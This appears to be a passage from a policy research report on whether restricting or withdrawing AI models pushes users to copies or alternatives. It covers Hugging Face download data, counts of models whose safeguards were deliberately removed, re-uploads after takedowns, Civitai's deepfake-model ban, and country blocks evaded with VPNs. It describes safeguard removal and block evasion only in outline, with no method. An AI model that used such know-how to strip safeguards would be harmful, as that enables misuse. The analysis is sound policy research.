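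The second row comes from a table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. That table appears to draw on the same project as the first row, but it gives China more than twice the share that the first row does. The third row comes from the platform's own report, Hugging Face (2026). The percentages in the last row come from cumulative totals of 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones.

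The counts differ partly because they credit downloads to different parties. If an online group quantizes a Qwen model, Longpre and colleagues can credit its downloads either to the group or to Alibaba, the original developer. Their ranking by country appears to credit the uploader, since unaffiliated individuals and international online groups have a combined share of 58%. Those two categories have only 21% in the table from The Decoder, as one would expect if it credited copies to the original developer. The counts also treat repeat downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day, and find 2.2 billion downloads for all countries over five years. The table lists 2.7 billion for China alone in 2025.

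For the displacement claim, a model's origin matters less than where it runs. Someone who downloads Qwen and runs it at home is using a Chinese model, but no Chinese company sees the requests. Adding such downloads to figures for foreign API use would mix private use with use that a provider can observe.

### The safeguard-free part

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most recent detailed count of models without safeguards. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then classified each one and rejected 30% as false matches. The other 12,360, well under 1% of what Hugging Face hosts, consisted of:

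- 3,471 originals, meaning models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards;
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models;
- 547 models made by merging others;
- 178 datasets for training models to behave harmfully.

There were about 2.4 copies per original on average, but the number varied widely between models. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls below two. The company calculated the average by dividing total copies by total originals, so some originals may have none.

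Many people make these models, but few redistribute them on a large scale. Of at least 1,055 producers, 61% published only one model. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Two of them published mostly safeguard-free models. The third had converted more than 26,000 models, of which a small share were safeguard-free. One of the three is no longer on the platform. 10a Labs infers that changes at a few redistributors would affect more of the supply than changes at the same number of producers. This is plausible in the short run, but conversion is partly automated and needs no special access, so other accounts could replace them.

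The models are also small enough to run privately. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries, and at 4 bits their weights take up 1.5 to 4 GB.

The Chinese-origin share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. A general turn to Chinese models among developers of every kind would explain this more simply than a move to foreign suppliers in response to American policy. Lambert and Brand find that the Chinese share of all new fine-tuned and adapted models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. They leave out quantized copies, so the two series are not strictly comparable, but makers of safeguard-free models do not seem unusually drawn to Chinese ones. 10a Labs reaches the same view. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin entries, which 10a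 Labs attributes to Qwen's wide availability.

Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, then about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. More than two fifths of all the originals in the study date from that later period. The increase coincided with the release of software that automates the removal of safeguards, which producers used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. The software probably does not explain the whole increase, because producers still made about 150 originals a month in other ways, well above the earlier average.

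### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 safeguard-free models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) profiled 8,608, according to 10a Labs. These totals include many of the same models, so they should not be added together. They also do not show a trend, because the studies looked for different things at different times.

The count depends heavily on how a study defines the models it includes. 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Lin and colleagues counted any language model without adequate safeguards, including base models that never had them. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The most downloaded entry on their list is a base model from the French developer Mistral AI, with nearly 20 million downloads. People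 use base models for many ordinary purposes.

The wider definition strongly affects the download figures. The 11,598 models average 15,461 downloads each, which implies a total of about 179 million. The ten most popular models account for about 85 million, or 47%, and include several general-purpose models. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a model with its safeguards removed.

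The counts also cover different periods. Lin and colleagues include models from as early as March 2022 but stop before the surge of late 2025, which falls within 10a Labs' study period. Sokhansanj's total is lower partly because the paper appeared in September 2025, also before the surge. The unit of counting may matter more than the period. Counting only originals would have reduced 10a Labs' total from 12,360 to 3,471, a bigger difference than any between the three published totals.

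In the two larger studies, compressed copies make up about three quarters of the models (Lin and colleagues) and two thirds of the repositories (10a Labs).

The studies differ in how well they checked their classifications. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on models' descriptions and on their links to parent models and training data, so that it could recognise a model without safeguards even if the description didn't mention their absence. On 2,436 labelled models, its precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and its recall (the share of true cases it found) were both about 99%. This test was probably easier than the real task, because the labelled examples were clear cases, either models advertised as uncensored or official releases with documented safety training. But the researchers also ran a sample of 84 models that the network had labelled safeguard-free,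 and report that all of them lacked safeguards.

10a Labs relied on one pass by GPT-5 and did not compare its labels with human judgements. Lin and colleagues' test of an older general-purpose model, Llama 3.3, gives some idea of the possible error. It classified their labelled examples from the descriptions alone with 88% precision and 85% recall. GPT-5 may well do better, but if its precision were also 88%, roughly 1,500 of the 12,360 entries would be mistakes, and it would probably have missed other repositories that belonged in the count. Errors of that size would not change the finding that thousands of such models are available, but they could shift finer figures, such as the number of copies per original.

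### What the supply implies about displacement

A count of repositories gives an unused model the same weight as a popular one. Only about 8% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had more than 10,000 downloads, even under their broad definition. Use can also change independently of supply. According to 10a Labs, applications built on models without safeguards began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the surge in uploads.

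Download counts come closer to measuring use, but they don't show how many people use a model. On Hugging Face, as Lambert and Brand explain, any request for a model's files can count as a download, so software that fetches a model for every automatic test inflates the total. Downloads understate use when a company downloads a model once and serves thousands of customers from that copy. Longpre and colleagues remove some repetition by counting each user once a day, but they can't observe what happens to a file after it is downloaded. Copies are also hosted elsewhere. Lin and colleagues traced a third of their safeguard-free models to five other platforms, and 10a Labs did not search the Chinese repositories ModelScope and Gitee.

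Timing is a more basic problem with treating these counts as evidence of displacement, because most of the growth came while anyone could still download open weights. Total downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track rose sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. The US control on weights had never covered published models, and China did not propose its own control until October 2026. Restrictions on online services in some countries may have pushed people towards downloads, but worldwide totals cannot separate that effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

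The counts indicate that a person who lost access to one open-weight model could usually find another, often in a form that runs on a computer they already own. The displacement rate could therefore be high if a government or platform withdraws a model after publication, although the counts don't measure that rate.

Counts of quantized models are less informative about models that developers never release, because redistributors cannot copy a file they don't have. A large number of copies is therefore weaker evidence against restricting future releases than against trying to recall past ones.

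Repository data could still show displacement if the analysis started from a specific restriction, such as a platform removing a popular model on a known date. If downloads of the model's surviving quantized copies then rose while downloads of comparable models did not, at least some users probably moved to the copies. A researcher would need daily download figures from before the removal, a comparison group of models of similar size and age, and a way to distinguish former users from people attracted by the publicity.

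## What happened when models were removed or withheld

Since 2023, developers and hosts have removed or withheld models several times. These cases test the displacement claim more directly than repository totals do, because in each one a developer or host restricted the weights themselves on a known date.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and by mid-March hobbyists were running 4-bit copies on laptops. A single leak was enough to defeat the approval process. It does not show what share of the people Meta would have turned away used the leaked copy instead, because file-sharing networks keep no central record of who downloads a file. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023, which removed most people's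 reason to use the leaked one.

### Models that their developers withdrew

A model can remain available after its developer withdraws it, because people may already have copied it. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the language model WizardLM 2, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post of 16 April that Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised for skipping toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or abusive output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The technology news site concluded that nobody could remove the model from the internet. It gave no download figures for the original or the copies, so the case shows that the model stayed available but not how many people used it.

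Even if the withdrawal had stopped people from using WizardLM 2, it might not have reduced harm. OctoAI, a company that sold access to hosted models, published a toxicity test in which WizardLM 2 scored 98.33 and Mixtral 8x22B, the model it was built from, scored 89.46 (higher is better). On that measure, a user who went back to Mixtral would have been using a worse model. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and a toxicity test does not measure whether a model can help with serious crime.

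The New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them had called for withdrawing models that could still produce child abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

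A volunteer group had put a copy of Runway's model on Hugging Face by 7 September. The site displayed 3.77 million downloads for it in late April 2025 and 2.36 million in early November. The number could fall because it counts recent downloads, not a running total. More than a year after the removal, people and their software were still downloading the model millions of times a month. They lost no quality, since the description of another archived copy says its file has the same hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents) as Runway's.

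These figures are good evidence that a copy can keep a withdrawn model in heavy use, but calculating a displacement rate would require a comparable figure for Runway's own page before the removal. Downloads of the main copy fell by 37% between April and November, and those of a companion model for editing parts of an image fell by 86%. Both copies stayed online throughout, so lost access can't explain these falls, and the decline isn't evidence that the removal slowly worked. The model was simply old; according to the archived copy's description, it is several generations behind, and its uploader keeps it for purposes such as testing older software.

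### Licences and approval

Some developers leave weights online but require users to accept a licence or apply for approval first, and some licences exclude people in the EU. Anyone who obtains the file can upload a copy, quantized or not, to a page without these conditions. Others can then download it easily, but the uploader cannot grant them legal rights that the developer has withheld.

Switching to another copy of a removed model can take little effort. A user on Hugging Face's forum wanted to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further but could not accept the licence because Runway's page was gone. Someone replied and directed them to the volunteers' copy. The user was trying to comply with the licence and no rule excluded them, so the exchange is weak evidence about people whom a developer wants to keep out.

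Ungated copies probably weaken licence conditions unevenly. A company that sells a product in the EU still lacks permission to use an excluded model, and the developer can sue it. Someone running the same model at home has little reason to fear discovery. Researchers would need to know how many downloads of ungated copies come from the excluded region to find out how far a regional exclusion fails. Hosts can estimate this from users' internet addresses, but public download counts don't include it.

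### The ban on models of real people

The best-documented case of a host removing models is Civitai, an image-model sharing site with about 3 million registered users by late 2024. Most of the files on it are adapters, small add-ons that steer a general image model towards a particular subject or style. Some reproduce the face and body of an identifiable person, and people use these to make sexual images without that person's consent. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found more than 34,000 models on the site labelled as depicting a celebrity, including 975 uploaded by one user. People had downloaded all the celebrity models together almost 15 million times.

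Civitai began in August 2024 by prohibiting users from offering payment for models or images of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 payment offers made on the site between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 that asked for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and report that such offers continued after the prohibition. They don't compare monthly rates before and after the prohibition, so it may have reduced the number of these offers.

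Civitai unevenly enforced its rule that depictions of real people be non-sexual. A notice of the rule appeared on only 14 of the 24 offers for explicit material. The people making these offers had no need to go elsewhere, so their continued activity was not displacement.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, published just after the announcement, predicted in its headline that the ban would badly damage the trade in non-consensual sexual images.

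Users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first signalled a change of policy. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period before deleting their models. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. According to the same article, Civitai deleted at least 50,000. Wagner and Cetinić (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, had counted 33,804 adapters of real people on Civitai in January. Their figure of 5,000 for Hugging Face comes from 404 Media, so it is not a second count.

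On these numbers, somewhere between a tenth and a seventh of the banned models had reappeared on the second host after about two months. That is far from complete displacement, but it could mislead in either direction:

- It leaves out copies on other sites and on private machines. Someone who had already downloaded an adapter could go on using it without leaving any trace in public data.
- It counts models, not use. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the models could account for most of the former downloads.
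- It treats a copy as equivalent to the original listing. The new uploads had generic names, and a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. People who had come across such models while browsing Civitai probably found fewer of them afterwards.

The ban may also have discouraged people from making new models, which a count of old files would not show. Wagner and Cetinić describe how Civitai had rewarded the makers of these models with a public leaderboard for celebrity creators. An archive preserves existing models but does not reward anyone for adding more. The number of new models of real people across all sites would therefore be a better measure of the ban's lasting success than the number of old ones still available. Even then, a fall could partly reflect Civitai's decision to close its site to UK visitors in July 2025, two months after the ban.

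Hugging Face could have stopped much of the re-uploading. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, though 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly bans models of real people. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a handful of accounts had uploaded much of the material. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them, but others stayed up and the most prolific uploaders kept their accounts.

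The models moved to a channel where a company could see and delete them, rather than to private disks. The ban was much less effective because the second host acted on only part of what journalists reported to it. This supports a narrower conclusion than the displacement claim, which is that one host's ban is less effective when another large host doesn't enforce a similar one.

### The redistributor that disappeared

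One of the three largest redistributors of safeguard-free models disappeared from Hugging Face after the company 10a Labs finished collecting data for its study in March 2026. The account had published 936 compressed copies, which made up about three quarters of its output and 11% of the compressed copies in the study. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed it. It writes that the copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but gives no counts of available copies or downloads from before and after the account disappeared.

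The statement could mean that other people had saved this account's files and uploaded them again, or that other accounts had made their own copies of the same originals. The second is probably more common, since redistributors usually work from the original model, but its importance depends on how much the accounts' collections overlap. If a redistributor has quantized 100 models and other accounts have quantized 80 of them, losing the redistributor removes 100 repositories but makes only 20 models unavailable in quantized form. Anyone who still has the originals can quantize those 20 again.

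The number of deleted repositories is also a poor measure of lost use. An archived listing from the account showed 114 and 157 recent downloads for two copies of a safeguard-free model with 8 billion parameters. Another of its listings showed about 1,400 for one copy of an ordinary coding model. These few files can't represent the whole collection, but the differences between them are a reason not to treat the 936 deletions as equal losses to users.

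10a Labs uses this case to argue that removing an original model does not meaningfully reduce availability, because copies survive. It also argues that changes among the few large redistributors would matter more. The case fits these arguments badly because the vanished account was a redistributor, not a producer of originals. If its copies survived, removing even a very large redistributor may change little. If they did not, the case is evidence that action against redistributors can work, but not that copies persist. A before-and-after count could have shown which happened.

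The study also found that at least 1,011 accounts redistributed safeguard-free models, which means many people could take over the work. The largest account accepts public requests and has about 3,000 discussion threads for them, so users can easily ask for a missing model. But much of the conversion work therefore depends on one group.

Copies can also disappear because of storage limits. In a notice that seems to date from early 2026, a redistributor with about 50 terabytes of files told users that Hugging Face's limits had forced it to pause new conversions and that it would have to remove some old copies. It added that few others produced copies in the same specialised format, so most models had no alternative copy in that format. A model with dozens of copies in a common format is probably safe from such losses, but an old or obscure one may not be, and its survival then depends on whether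 somebody keeps paying for storage.

Removal might have more effect where software developers get their models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend safeguard-free models. The descriptions of 43% of them mention one registry, from which a developer can install a model with a single command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use or recommend a single family of models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in that registry. If the registry dropped the family, a skilled developer could still get the file elsewhere, but people who chose it because it was easy to install might not bother. This is plausible because 10a Labs found that new applications followed ease of installation more closely than the number of uploads, but it is untested because the registry did not remove the family during the study.

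### What a better test would record

A researcher would have to start collecting data before a removal or obtain the host's logs afterwards. The data would need to include daily downloads of the removed models and of comparable ones, new uploads, who removed the models, and how much warning they gave. The amount of warning matters because Civitai's users took advantage of the warning they got.

When a site removes some models but keeps similar ones, the ones it keeps can serve as a comparison group. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site deleted models imitating the Chinese president's voice but kept equivalent ones of Joe Biden. If copies of the Xi models then spread to other sites faster than copies of the Biden models, the removal would be the likely cause.

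A researcher can use hashes to find exact duplicates of a model file even under a false name, which is how 404 Media could match re-uploaded files to deleted ones. Quantization changes the file and therefore its hash, so a search for exact matches would miss quantized copies, which matter most to the displacement claim. The researcher would also have to use the descriptions that link a copy to its parent model, or compare the weights.

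With those data, a first estimate of the displacement rate is

d = extra downloads of copies ÷ downloads the removed models would otherwise have had.

Suppose the removed models had 100,000 downloads a month and copies elsewhere had 10,000. Over the following month, comparable models lose 10% of their downloads, so without the removal the expected figures would be 90,000 and 9,000. If the copies instead receive 36,000, the extra 27,000 downloads are 30% of the 90,000 expected for the removed models, which gives a displacement rate of 30%. This estimate will be too low if many people already had the files and kept using them, and too high if news of the removal attracted people who had never wanted the models before.

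Download counts don't measure harm, so the study would also need an outcome such as the number of victims who report sexual images of themselves. Reports can rise because a helpline becomes better known. This is another reason to compare the trends for people depicted by models the host removed and people depicted by models that stayed up.

Studying withheld models requires a different design, because there are no original downloads to compare with. Alibaba could provide a case, because it has published the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of others. A researcher could follow developers who had adopted an open Qwen release and, when a newer model is closed, record how many stay with the open release, switch to another company's open weights or pay for Alibaba's API. Only the developers who pay for the API would move to a channel that Alibaba can observe.

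## Country-level blocks on AI services

Governments and developers have also blocked online AI services in whole countries. These blocks begin on a known date or follow a known border, so researchers can compare people inside the blocked country with similar people outside it. The results can show how hard people try to keep using a tool, but they apply only partly to open weights, because the blocks don't affect downloaded files.

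Someone who loses access to an AI service can evade the block, switch to a service that is still available, or stop using such services. Evasion and switching both raise the displacement rate, but different parties can observe the use in each case.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. This assumes that, without the block, Italian users would have changed in the same way as the others.

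The paper reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. It measured output as the chance that a user published a new version of a program on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance averaged 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points. The paper's rounded figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 9% to 91%. These users' total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

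A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant overall change in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. They estimated a rise of about 3%, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 9% rise, so a large overall loss is unlikely.

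Less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later) were about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. Project owners also accepted more of the changes they suggested. ChatGPT's code may have contained errors that these users were slow to spot, or ChatGPT may have distracted them. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the increase in accepted changes remained clear, but the increase in output became less certain. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis with false dates for the block, including the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern.

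A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. The three estimates use different samples and measures, so they need not agree. None of them measures how many people kept using ChatGPT. A developer's output could have held steady because the developer evaded the block, because ChatGPT had never helped much, or because another tool took its place. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, and a developer who switched to it would still have been using a service whose provider could monitor it.

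Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for evasion in daily data on Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) and on connections to an anonymity network. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Searches were 52 index points above the expected level on the first working day, and the difference faded over the next three. Google scales the index to the busiest day in the period, so the points do not measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN. One type of connection to the anonymity network rose by about 9% over the week, while the standard type barely changed.

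These increases are good evidence that some Italians tried to evade the block. They aren't enough to calculate a displacement rate, because neither series records who used ChatGPT before the block or who reached it afterwards. The decline in searches is also ambiguous, since people stop searching whether they have found a workaround or given up.

Evasion also makes the effect of losing ChatGPT harder to measure. As *Beyond Code* notes, people who keep their access dilute the estimate:

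measured effect = (1 − share who evade) × effect of actually losing access.

If 40% of the affected developers had evaded the block, a measured fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of 14.5% among those who lost access. A small measured effect could therefore mean that the block did little harm to anyone or that many people evaded it.

Italy's block is also weak evidence on whether users switch to open-weight models, because it came only weeks after the LLaMA leak, when few good ones existed. Many more are available now, so a similar block today would probably move a larger share of use to privately run models.

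### Scientific papers from countries without official access

Italy's block lasted a month, whereas OpenAI has excluded some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, since it launched ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied whether scientists in the excluded countries used it anyway. They had no account records, so they inferred use from the wording of abstracts. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release and trained a classifier to distinguish the polished versions from the originals.

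They applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from 2019 to early 2024. About 234,000 were in biology and medicine, and 106,000 were in fields such as computing, mathematics and physics. By August 2023, the estimated rate of ChatGPT use was about 22% for preprints from China and 11% for those from countries with official access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, preprints with no author in a country with official access were more likely than others to show signs of ChatGPT use, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other fields, after adjustment for subject and month.

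Detectors of AI-written text often wrongly flag work by non-native English speakers. None of the excluded countries is predominantly English-speaking, so this bias could have produced a false difference. Bao and colleagues checked for it using preprints from before ChatGPT existed, in which almost every positive result must have been an error.

| Preprints from before ChatGPT | Flagged, countries without official access | Flagged, countries with official access |
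|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 2.35% | 2.01% |
| Computing, mathematics, physics and related fields | 2.77% | 4.45% |

The error rates are close in biology and medicine, and in the other fields they are lower for the excluded countries. Bias against non-native English therefore can't explain a difference of several percentage points.

Differences in how scientists use ChatGPT could also bias the comparison between countries. A scientist who asks it to translate or rewrite a whole abstract leaves more traces than one who asks it to correct two sentences. If Chinese authors made heavier edits, the classifier would detect a larger share of the Chinese users even if ChatGPT was equally popular everywhere. Scientists in English-speaking countries may also have used it for programming or other work that leaves no trace in an abstract. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may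 not represent how people in different countries use the tool.

They also analysed the first ten weeks separately, because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot and a positive result was unlikely to come from a competitor. They found no significant difference between countries with and without official access, which they treat as evidence that the restriction did not substantially reduce use. But there was little use for the restriction to reduce, since the estimated starting levels for those weeks, 2.6% and 5.5% in the two collections, were only slightly above the error rates for countries with access. Many preprints posted in December 2022 and January 2023 were probably written before ChatGPT came out.

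Use is easier to detect in the later data, but it is less certain which tool was used. The difference had appeared by the time Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. However, some people had earlier access by invitation, and LLaMA's weights were already circulating. If a scientist used one of these and it left similar traces, the study would count substitution as evasion. ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool at the time, so evasion probably explains most of the Chinese figure.

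Differences in demand are harder to rule out. Chinese scientists may benefit more from help with English than scientists elsewhere, so they might have used ChatGPT even more with official access. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher where access was barred. But more than 80% of the preprints from excluded countries came from China, so the test largely compares China with neighbours such as South Korea. It cannot separate the effect of the restriction from other differences between Chinese science and science in those countries, such as the pressure to publish in English.

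The displacement rate depends on how many Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT use with official access, which is unknown. If the share would have been 30%, the observed 22% means that the restriction prevented about a quarter of the use, but if it would have been 22% anyway, the restriction prevented none. The data support the finding that the restriction failed to keep use low among scientists, who had strong reasons to evade it and, as the paper notes, may be better at doing so than most people. That is more limited than Bao and colleagues' conclusion that the restriction was ineffective.

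### OpenAI and Anthropic exclude Chinese customers

Chinese authorities had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but until mid-2024 developers in China could still reach OpenAI's API, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start blocking this traffic on 9 July. GZERO Media notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government had ordered the block. OpenAI's list of supported places then covered 188 countries and regions, but not mainland China or Hong Kong.

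Chinese companies immediately began competing for these customers. Baidu offered a free migration service and free tokens to match their previous use of OpenAI's models, but charged for further training and custom development, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Alibaba Cloud offered 22 million free tokens. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten other developers made discounted migration offers.

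The offers show that sellers expected substitution, but not how many developers accepted or how many of those would have switched anyway. Some had a financial reason to switch, because Alibaba charged much less for its Qwen-plus model than OpenAI did for GPT-4, as Daily Sabah (2024) reported. Regulation may have been a reason for others. Chinese authorities had approved 117 domestic models for public release by March 2024, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), and were cracking down on the use of foreign AI services. A company planning a product for the Chinese public already had good reason to build it on an approved model.

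An invented example shows why the displacement rate alone would not settle how much oversight the cut-off cost. Suppose 1,000 Chinese developers used OpenAI's API before July 2024:

| Response to the cut-off | Developers | Who can observe the use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evade it and keep using OpenAI's models | 250 | OpenAI, which may not know who the real customer is, and any reseller in between |
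| Switch to a Chinese company's API | 600 | The Chinese company and the authorities that can compel it |
| Run open weights on their own machines | 50 | The developers themselves |
| Stop | 100 | – |

The displacement rate is 90%, but only 5% of the original developers have moved to a channel that no provider can monitor. Developers who evade the cut-off through shadow APIs could lose more than the table shows, because an audit has raised doubts about whether these resellers supply the models they advertise. The 600 who switch to a Chinese API are under a provider's oversight, but OpenAI and the US government can no longer learn from any misuse among them.

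If a policy is meant to slow a rival country, the quality of the substitute may matter more than the loss of monitoring. If the Chinese models were worse, the cut-off still put the 600 at a disadvantage. But their fees and feedback would help Chinese developers improve. Some of those developers publish their weights. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a newsletter article on the cut-off, pointed to Alibaba's open Qwen2 as a sign of how advanced Chinese models already were. A restriction on a closed model could therefore contribute to better open-weight models later. The size of this effect is unknown, and Chinese companies had strong reasons to improve their models anyway.

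Anthropic did not operate in China in 2024 either, and in September 2025 it also excluded companies with majority Chinese ownership. The ownership rule covers subsidiaries outside China, which a location-based block misses. Those subsidiaries would also respond differently from developers inside China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, could buy from any other American developer that restricted only by location. Its use would then have moved to another provider under US jurisdiction, not to a less governed channel.

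### DeepSeek's share where US services are scarce

If exclusion by American companies pushes people towards Chinese services, those services should be popular in the excluded countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) appears to show this. The four highest market shares it gives for DeepSeek's chatbot are all in countries where US services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. It estimates these shares from anonymised data that Microsoft collects from devices. Microsoft adjusts its figures on AI use for differences in devices, internet access and population.

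The last column below is DeepSeek's market share multiplied by total AI use. It is only a rough guide, because market share may not be the same as share of users.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people who used AI, second half of 2025 | Implied share of working-age people who used DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
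| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

A service can reach a high share without anyone switching to it. Suppose 50 people use an American chatbot and 50 use DeepSeek. If the American company withdraws and all 50 of its users give up AI, DeepSeek's share rises from 50% to 100%. The data for Belarus, Cuba and Russia are consistent with a large loss of use of this kind, because total AI use in each was at most about half the world average of 16.3%. This isn't proof that restrictions suppressed use, since poverty, poor internet access or language could also explain the low figures.

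Other causes could explain DeepSeek's popularity among people who use AI. Microsoft notes that the chatbot is free and requires no credit card, which matters where people have little money or can't make international payments. It also reports that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, helped by promotion and partnerships with Chinese companies such as Huawei. Euronews (2026) lists Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda among the African countries where DeepSeek did well. In many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). People who use the default chatbot may never have tried an American one.

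In China, state policy and language both favour domestic services. DeepSeek's launch is also a simpler explanation for the growth in Chinese AI use than OpenAI's block on API traffic, and it fits the timing. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom* links the growth to the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, six months after the block. A cheap and capable product can attract people who had never used AI, and they would not count as displaced by the block.

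The 89% estimate of DeepSeek's share may also be too high. Microsoft's measurements still omit some newer AI services, and the company expects broader coverage in its next edition to raise China's total in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the second-quarter 2026 edition. DeepSeek's real share was lower if the missing services include its Chinese competitors and the January estimates also omitted them.

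A later edition, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), covers total AI use and does not update DeepSeek's shares. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. Limited access to American services evidently did not stop growth in these countries, but they started from a low base. The fastest growth was in South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Microsoft links the growth in South Korea and Japan to American models becoming much better at the local languages. Rapid growth alone therefore does not show that users are compensating for a restriction.

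Worldwide AI use reached 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). Because so many people start using AI each quarter, researchers trying to distinguish people who switched services from new users would need to follow the same users over time, or at least count each service's users before and after a restriction.

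### Blocks on DeepSeek's own services

Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app in 2025, and several governments, including Australia's, banned it from official devices. An app block covers the public but affects only DeepSeek's own service. A device ban covers far fewer people but is easier to enforce, because an employer can inspect the machines it manages. Officials can still use the chatbot on personal phones, where their employer cannot see what information they enter.

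Microsoft's data are a poor guide to whether the app blocks worked. DeepSeek had very few users in South Korea in the second half of 2025, but Microsoft attributes this to established alternatives that already met local needs, and it found equally low use in Israel. South Korea had also become the world's second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions. Many Koreans who might have used DeepSeek probably already had another chatbot, so the restriction may have caused little displacement because few people wanted DeepSeek.

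Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, unlike those of ChatGPT's. A block on DeepSeek's app leaves at least three ways to use the same or a related model: through a company that hosts the weights in another country, on a private machine, or by evading the block and using DeepSeek's own service. The largest models don't fit on home computers, so a hosted copy is the more realistic substitute for most people.

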